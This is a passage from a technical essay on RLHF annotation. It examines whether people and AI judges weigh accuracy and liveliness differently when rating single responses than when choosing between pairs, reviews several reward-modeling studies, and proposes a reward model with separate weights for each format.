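where $z_k(y)$ is the amount of attribute $k$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A rating is $J$ sorted into seven categories, with cut-off points that can differ from person to person, which also handles the ceiling. An acceptance means that $J$ is above the threshold, and a choice goes to the response with the higher $J$.

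The coefficient $\gamma_k$, the interaction between response mode and attribute $k$, is how much the attribute's coefficient changes when people who see one response decide instead of rating. The coefficient $\delta_k$ is the change from seeing a second response, and $\eta_k$ is any extra change when people both decide and see a second response.

A nonzero interaction isn't yet evidence of a change in attribute weights, since lower noise in one format would also produce it. The test therefore has to compare ratios:

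$$\Delta = \ln\frac{b_1^{C}}{b_2^{C}} - \ln\frac{b_1^{R}}{b_2^{R}}$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the total coefficients of accuracy and liveliness, and the superscripts mark whether they come from choices or ratings. If the rating coefficients are 1 and 0.5 and the choice coefficients are 2 and 1, both ratios are 2 and $\Delta$ is zero. If the choice coefficients were 2 and 0.5, their ratio would be 4 and $\Delta$ would be 0.69.

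*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) uses the same cancellation to compare AI models that book hotels. Models that choose more consistently have larger coefficients for both price and quality, but the ratio of the two coefficients is almost unrelated to consistency (correlation −0.09).

The ratio is unreliable when the attribute in the denominator has hardly any effect, so both attributes need to matter to most annotators. The experiment also needs precise estimates of their coefficients. If each of the four coefficients has an independent standard error of 5 percent, the standard error of $\Delta$ is about 0.10. A rise in the ratio from 1.5 to 2 gives a $\Delta$ of 0.29, which is nearly three standard errors and should be detectable. If the coefficients have standard errors of 15 percent, the same rise could easily go undetected.

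All of this assumes that judgments are roughly a weighted sum, but a test based on order doesn't need that assumption. It starts with a dull maple leaf answer that contains the mistake about the red pigment. One revision fixes the mistake, while the other leaves it in and adds the image of the tree packing its bags. In separate sessions, each annotator chooses between the two revisions several times and rates each of them several times. If she usually picks the corrected version but usually rates the lively one higher, stretching or rounding the scale can't explain the reversal. Unbiased noise can't explain it either, because the version she really prefers would still come out ahead more than half the time in both formats.

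The comparison has to be within each person because noise can reverse a majority across people even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 60 percent of annotators slightly prefer the corrected version and 40 percent strongly prefer the lively one. If choices are precise, the corrected version wins 60 percent of the time. If ratings are noisy, they might reflect the slight preferences correctly in only 55 percent of cases and the strong ones in 95 percent. The corrected version would then win only 35 percent of the time.

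Even a reversal within one person doesn't show whether her weights changed or her way of combining attributes did. To find out, researchers can repeat the comparison at other levels of accuracy and liveliness, as with the four gambles. A change of weights must favour the same attribute each time, so it can't be the whole explanation if choices favour accuracy more than ratings do in one pair but reliably less in another. Comparing good responses with poor ones would also show whether ratings are pulled towards the middle of the scale.

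### How 2026 studies measure attribute weights

Three studies from 2026 already have parts of this experiment. Chen and colleagues estimated how twelve features affected people's ratings, with a regression that compares responses within the same conversation:

$$R = a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots + b_{12} x_{12} + m + p + e$$

The rating $R$ of a response depends on its features, $x_1$ to $x_{12}$, and their weights, $b_1$ to $b_{12}$. $m$ and $p$ account for which AI model wrote the response and where the response appeared on the screen, and $e$ is random error. Each conversation has its own constant $a$, which absorbs whatever its responses share, including the prompt and the rater's habits, so a harsh rater doesn't distort the estimates.

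The data contain no separate choice task, so there is no matching regression for choices. People also rated up to four responses to the same prompt, so their ratings were probably closer to joint than to separate evaluation. Nobody varied the features on purpose, so a longer response may also be more informative. The computer-measured features captured some attributes poorly. For example, the density of numbers and names was meant to measure factual content but had almost no association with how factual people found a response.

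Estimating each person's weights would require annotators who do all four tasks to judge far more responses than participants did in Chen and colleagues' study, where a typical participant had just six conversations. People in that study differed reliably in how they weighted length, but across all twelve features, weights estimated from two halves of the same person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. Chen and colleagues call for a controlled study that varies the attributes and collects more judgments per person.

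AI judges can supply many more judgments. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 of them choose between responses in about 50,000 pairs. The researchers also asked each judge, separately and in both orders, which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. They then predicted the judge's overall choice from its attribute judgments:

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ picks A}) \approx \sigma\left(b_j + \mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{d}_j\right)$$

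The vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ records which response the judge thought had more of each attribute, $\mathbf{w}_j$ contains the weights, and $b_j$ is a constant. Each judge's weights were highly reproducible, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99 across different halves of the data. The average correlation between judges' weights was 0.61, and it fell only to 0.58 when the researchers used one shared set of attribute judgments for everyone, so the judges seem to differ in what they value as well as in what they notice.

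Cao and colleagues collected only pairwise choices, but their method would extend easily to ratings. The same judge could rate each response on its own, and a second regression on the same attribute judgments would give a set of rating weights. A correlation of about 0.95 between a judge's rating weights and choice weights would mean that the format hardly matters, while one near 0.6 would mean that changing the format matters about as much as changing the judge. Because a correlation ignores the overall size of the weights, different amounts of noise in the two formats wouldn't produce the lower correlation if both sets of weights were estimated precisely enough.

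Such a study still wouldn't replace one that varies the attributes, because a judge that likes a response overall may rate it as clearer and more accurate than it is. This risk is greatest for the attributes that matter most here. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed about which response was more factually accurate only 64 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for attributes in general. Planting a known error in one response would remove the need to ask judges which response is more accurate.

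Kireyev varied the attributes of hotels rather than AI responses. He gave 28 AI models 3,600 booking tasks based on real New York hotels, including 1,800 pairwise choices. The price, review score and several other details changed each time a hotel appeared. Each task ran in both orders so that a preference for the first option wouldn't bias the weights. Kireyev excluded five models from the estimates because they picked the first option at least 88 percent of the time. For the 20 models with reliable coefficients, one extra point on a ten-point review score was worth between $68 and $1,071 a night.

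The dollar values also depended on the prompt. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before it answered lowered the value it placed on a review point from $1,020 to $147. Telling Gemma 2 9B that it was acting for a client raised its value from $70 to $215. Kireyev attributes such shifts to how sharply a model chooses, because the models still preferred better reviews and their ranking stayed similar. But a dollar value is a ratio of two weights, so a change in sharpness that scaled both weights equally would cancel out. Phi-4 Mini's sevenfold drop suggests that its trade-off between price and reviews changed, unless the price coefficient was too small to estimate well. Prompts for ratings and choices should therefore be identical except for the answer they ask for.

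Kireyev collected no ratings, but the hotel tasks could provide an unusually clear test of scale compatibility, because it is clear before seeing the results which attribute resembles which scale. A review score of 8.2 out of 10 resembles a rating out of 10, and a nightly price resembles an answer in dollars. If the models rated each hotel out of 10, compatibility predicts that review scores would gain weight relative to price. If they estimated what a night there was worth in dollars, price should gain weight instead.

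## What developers can do when the two formats disagree

Suppose that over several sessions an annotator consistently chooses the accurate answer about maple leaves but rates the lively one higher. Training on her choices or her ratings will produce different chatbots. Collecting more labels of either kind won't show which chatbot is better, so the developer has to decide which weights to trust.

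### Which weights to trust

One view is that neither format deserves more trust than the other. If people partly build their preferences while answering, as Slovic argued, the annotator may have had no prior ranking of the two answers for either format to measure. Her ratings and choices show how she weighs accuracy and liveliness under different conditions. This view is a useful warning against calling one format biased merely because it disagrees with the other, but it doesn't tell the developer what to train the chatbot on.

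Developers could also favor the format closest to the system's use when the reader's reaction matters most. People who ask a chatbot a question usually read one answer, which is more like rating a single response than choosing between two. Single ratings seem a good guide to how a reader will react to a bedtime story, for example, and that reaction may be almost all that matters. However, someone who enjoys the lively answer about maple leaves still comes away with a false belief about the red pigment. When the consequences of an answer matter more than the reader's reaction, as with a question about a drug dose, a format that helps annotators notice mistakes is better, even if no user ever sees two answers side by side.

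A developer could also show annotators their reversals and ask which judgment they stand by. The annotator would learn that she rated the lively answer 6 and the accurate one 5 but chose the accurate one. If she hadn't noticed the lively answer's mistake when she was rating, her choice should count for more, because she would have rated that answer differently had she known. If she noticed it both times, her decision is harder to interpret. Resolving a reversal is a new task, with both answers in view and some pressure to give a reason, so it may itself favour the attribute that is easiest to justify. Another reason for caution is that some participants in Wu's experiment defended choices they had never made. Asking her again a few weeks later would at least show whether she still stands by her decision.

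These views can be combined. Showing people their reversals is most useful when one of the judgments rests on an oversight. When an annotator knows all the relevant facts and still makes different trade-offs in the two formats, there may be no further fact about what she really prefers. The developer then has to choose the weights based on what the system is for, and should openly disclose that choice.

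### Checking for a stable preference

Before choosing between formats, a developer can check whether people's answers are stable within each one. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this question of validity comes before the question of how to combine labels. They distinguish genuine preferences from preferences people construct on the spot, measurement errors, and "non-attitudes", which are answers people give only because someone asked.

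Ghafouri and colleagues looked for all four in two datasets of numeric scores. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. For example, one annotator scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If so, the weights of two attributes shifted without any change of format. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the breakdown doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

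In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36 percent of ratings of similar prompts differed by at least 15 points, but more than half of these comparisons involved prompts that differed in meaning, so some of the differences were justified. Three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words are more informative. For these pairs, 29 percent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17 percent by more than 30. One annotator rated a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

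The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. This doesn't prove that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 is automatically consistent, so the limit of the scale may partly explain why the consistent annotators gave higher ratings.

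One objection to their argument is that better statistical models of noise could account for these problems. They reply that a non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains information that holds only for a particular way of asking. A developer should therefore discard non-attitudes and interpret constructed preferences with care, but a single noise term can't distinguish them. They answer the objection that errors average out in large datasets by arguing that systematic errors need not. They also reject inattention as the whole explanation, because annotators who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and the inconsistency depended on content and wording. To limit cost, they suggest repeating only a small subset of items. They concede that nobody knows how widespread the problem is, or whether filtering labels this way produces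 better reward models.

Neither analysis compared scores with choices, but the method extends easily to both. A developer could have the same annotators repeat a few hundred ratings and a few hundred choices. If an annotator contradicts herself within a format, her reversals between formats mean little. If she is stable within each format but reverses between them, her answers fit the description of a constructed preference, and the format is part of what her labels measure. But stability alone doesn't make a format trustworthy, since an annotator who always picks the longer response is perfectly stable.

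### Scoring attributes before choosing

Collecting both formats in one sitting is cheaper than running separate sessions, but one task may affect the other. For example, annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a 2024 dataset by Wang and colleagues, saw a prompt with two responses and first scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better and by how much, and wrote a reason. They could not call a tie, and could avoid choosing only by declaring both responses invalid.

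Scoring first could make the later choice resemble the ratings even if the annotator isn't trying to be consistent. An annotator who has just thought about five particular attributes may give less weight to one that wasn't on the form, such as charm.

The guidelines for choosing may have had the opposite effect. They ranked instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and told annotators to favour the higher-ranked attribute in any trade-off, which is close to telling them to produce the prominence effect. They also told annotators to call a response "slightly better" only if the two responses didn't differ in instruction-following or correctness. If choices in this dataset give those two attributes more weight than the helpfulness ratings do, the guidelines could be the reason, regardless of how people naturally choose.

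The written reasons don't show which influence was stronger. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify what each reason discussed. It found helpfulness in 78 percent of them, correctness in 61 percent, and stylistic qualities such as being engaging or funny in only 6 percent. They take this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. But annotators may have named the attributes they had just scored, or the ones that sounded most respectable, regardless of what drove their choices. The reasons didn't help in training either. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1 percent on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 percent for one trained only to name the winner.

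Developers can measure the effect of scoring first by having a random half of the annotators choose before they score, then comparing the two halves' choices.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label. The models had similar overall scores, but their scores on different kinds of task are more informative about weights. In the benchmark, "Chat" compares good answers with bad ones, "Chat-Hard" compares great answers with good ones, "Safety" tests refusal of unsafe requests, and "Reasoning" compares correct with incorrect maths and code.

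| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled by strength of preference | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, started from the regression model | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

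The plain Bradley–Terry model was better than the regression model at recognising correct maths and code, but worse on safety and on close calls between good answers. The loss function explains most of this contrast, because the scaled version learned from the same choices as the plain one and its results are much closer to those of the regression model. One might expect the same contrast if correctness counted for more in choices than in ratings, but the format need not explain any of it.

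When Wang and colleagues continued training the regression model on choices, only the scaled loss improved its overall score. The model reached 92.7 percent with the plain loss and 93.0 with a third version, which requires a bigger gap in reward for stronger preferences. They reported each model's best-scoring saved version on the benchmark, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence. A developer who wants a single strong reward model might still reasonably use this method, but it doesn't show what trade-offs the combined model makes.

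### Choices for the order, ratings for the scale

Developers can also combine the formats by using each for a different purpose. For PPAINT, the dataset of Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues used the specialists' choices to order the paintings, and the specialists' most consistent ratings to convert that order into scores from 1 to 5.

They began by picking "anchors", up to six paintings for each combination of painting type and aesthetic dimension, whose average ratings were near 2, 3 or 4 and on which the specialists agreed most closely. They then processed the choices with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each painting has a latent quality $q$. After a comparison between paintings $i$ and $j$, the quality of $i$ changes as follows:

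$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + K\left[o_{ij} - \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. The second term in the brackets is the expected result given the current qualities, $\tau$ sets the scale, and $K$ is the step size. An unexpected win therefore raises a painting's quality more than an expected one. After each pass through all the comparisons, the method moves every anchor 15 percent of the way back towards the value for its rating. After 150 passes, the formula $s_i = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq_i + b)$ converts the qualities into scores, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the anchors.

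As a check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.995 and differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 points without anchors. The result therefore hardly depends on the algorithm. But both algorithms used the same choices and anchors, so their agreement doesn't show that ratings and choices measure the same thing.

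The procedure has to assume that the two formats agree. Suppose raters all give the lively maple leaf answer a 4 and the accurate one a 3, but everyone who compares them chooses the accurate one. If the lively answer is an anchor, its score stays near 4, and the choices push the accurate answer's score above it, perhaps to 4.3. If the accurate answer is the anchor, its score stays near 3, and the lively answer's score falls below it. The accurate answer's score would therefore depend on which answer was the anchor. In both cases, the procedure produces a single set of scores that doesn't show the disagreement.

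Agreement among raters doesn't protect against this, since rating may have shifted everyone's weights in the same way. A better test would be to compare the ratings and choices for pairs of anchors before combining the two kinds of data. If choices often favour the anchor with the lower rating, the developer should find out why instead of averaging the two. The method is safer for a narrow dimension such as brush technique than for overall quality, where raters have more attributes to trade off.

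### Learning from several kinds of feedback

Developers could also add other kinds of feedback, though this may not cancel out the quirks of each. Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds for agents in ten environments, including walking robots and traffic: ratings, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of poor behaviour, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Pairwise comparisons, the standard choice in reward learning, weren't consistently the best. The scores and comparisons for groups of situations generally led to the best behaviour, though demonstrations worked best in a swimming task.

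They also found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the resulting agent performed. In one task with a humanoid robot, rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward still produced nearly expert behaviour. A developer therefore can't predict how differently two chatbots will behave just from the correlation between their reward models, and has to compare the chatbots' responses.

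The simulated ratings and comparisons come from the same rewards, so they can't reproduce a difference in attribute weights between the two formats. A stretch of behaviour that gets a higher rating than another must have earned a higher return, so it also wins the comparison. Label noise occasionally reverses this order, but it doesn't systematically favour any attribute.

The reward for the walking robot HalfCheetah combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. Researchers could make the simulation relevant with a small change, by generating ratings from a reward that penalises effort heavily and comparisons from one that barely penalises it. They could then see whether the combined reward model produces a sensible compromise, an unstable gait, or behaviour that does badly under both rewards.

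### Changing the question or training the annotators

Developers can try to prevent a difference instead of correcting for it after collecting the labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn to choose the way a reward-learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1, and reaching the destination added 50.

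People can compare such paths by the points collected so far or by the quality of the decisions. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. One path goes three moves straight towards it and loses 3 points. Another spends three moves collecting two coins, loses only 1 point, and ends 11 moves away. The detour has the better score so far. But if the vehicle then drives directly to its destination, the straight path finishes with 40 points and the detour with 38, so the straight path reflects better decisions.

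The researchers tried three ways to move people towards each of these rules. They showed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the reworded versions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

| Change | Towards points so far | Towards quality of decisions |
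|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training on the same task | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training on a different task | Clear shift | No shift |
| Rewording the question | Small shift | Slight shift, may be chance |

The displays were tested with about 40 people per group, while the other experiments had only 9 or 10. In another experiment, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly shifted people towards a different one. So even a small change of wording can affect choices, but not always as intended.

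Getting people to follow a rule also didn't always improve the reward model. Most of the changes led to learned rewards that produced nearly optimal driving more often. But when people were trained on the same task to judge by points so far, the rewards learned from their choices did worse than the control group's, even though their choices fitted the algorithm's assumption much better.

All these tasks were choices, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the rules they studied usually coincide when a chatbot gives a single response. Applying the results to ratings and choices of AI responses is therefore an inference. The closest equivalent would be to train annotators on explicit trade-offs, such as how many points to deduct for a factual error compared with dull writing, and to ask the same question in both formats. The PPAINT specialists could consult reference works illustrating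 each score while they rated, a milder form of help that could also suit AI responses.

Training annotators can make the two formats agree without making either one right. The researchers could say that they had changed how people expressed a preference, not the preference itself, because they had told everyone how many points each event was worth. Nobody has such a list for maple leaf answers. If annotators learn to deduct three points for an error, their ratings and choices may both reflect the developer's weights. That is a reasonable goal for a company with a clear policy, but the labels are then no longer evidence of what the annotators themselves would prefer.

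### Separate weights for each format

When developers can't prevent the difference between formats, they could build a reward model that represents it explicitly. Some systems already measure attributes separately from setting their weights. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes one of them, ArmoRM. Its developers first train a network on ratings to predict a score for each attribute. They then freeze that network and train a second one on pairwise labels to set how much each score counts.

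This design settles disagreements in favor of the choice weights. However, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the paper that introduced ArmoRM, points out that some datasets contain pairwise labels converted from ratings. Choice weights fitted to those labels would therefore reflect ratings. Wang and colleagues instead trained a regression model on all five attributes and searched for the weights between −1 and 1 that worked best on RewardBench, so the benchmark determined the trade-offs.

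In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer to representing both formats. Both kinds of label train a shared network with two outputs, one that learns from choices with the Bradley–Terry loss and one that learns to predict attribute ratings by regression. In a test with prompts unlike the training data, they selected the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses and measured its quality with a separate "gold" reward model. The choice output alone did about as well as the average of the two outputs, and both methods did better than a model trained only on choices.

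Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high score on the output for choices guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The proof assumes that the two kinds of score are positively correlated overall. This is plausible, but correlated scores can still weight the attributes differently. The rating and choice models in the earlier example were strongly correlated, yet disagreed about one pair in six. The gold model had learned from preference data, so comparisons with it can't show whether the two formats lead to different trade-offs.

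A small extension of this design could. What follows is a proposal that appears to be untested. A shared network estimates the attributes $\mathbf{z}(x,y)$ of a response, and each format has its own weights:

$$r_R(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_R^{\top}\mathbf{z}(x,y), \qquad r_C(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_C^{\top}\mathbf{z}(x,y)$$

The ratings train $r_R$ by regression and the choices train $r_C$ with the Bradley–Terry loss. An extra penalty discourages the two sets of weights from differing without good reason:

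$$L = L_{\text{rating}} + L_{\text{pair}} + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\mathbf{w}_R}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_R\rVert} - \frac{\mathbf{w}_C}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_C\rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

Dividing each set of weights by its length makes the penalty depend only on the ratios between weights, so a noisier format or a compressed scale doesn't add to it. If $\lambda$ is very large, the ratios must be the same in both formats, as procedure invariance assumes, and if $\lambda$ is zero, they can differ freely.

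To see whether separate weights help, the developer can train the model with shared weights and with separate weights, then compare the two versions' predictions on new labels. In the example with accuracy and polish, a model with shared weights of 0.65 and 0.35 orders about 8 percent of pairs differently from the choice weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the predictions would differ on about 80 of 1,000 new choices. If annotators make random errors on a fifth of all pairs, the separate weights would match the labels on about 64 of those 80 and the shared weights on 16. That difference would be easy to detect, though real errors probably cluster in close pairs, which would make it smaller.

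The same people should supply both kinds of label. Developers should also name the attributes and measure them independently, for example by having a fact-checker count errors. If the network learns its own features instead, its predictions might improve because of a labeler habit tied to one format, such as picking the response on the right, and developers couldn't tell whether accuracy carried more weight.

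For best-of-n or further training, the developer still needs a single score. After putting both rewards on a common scale, that score could be

$$r_{\text{use}} = (1-t)\,r_R + t\,r_C$$

with $t$ between 0 and 1. Pooling the labels also produces a blend, but its proportions depend on how many labels of each kind the developer happened to buy. Here the developer has to pick $t$ and can give a reason for it, perhaps a value near 1 for medical questions and a lower one for bedtime stories.
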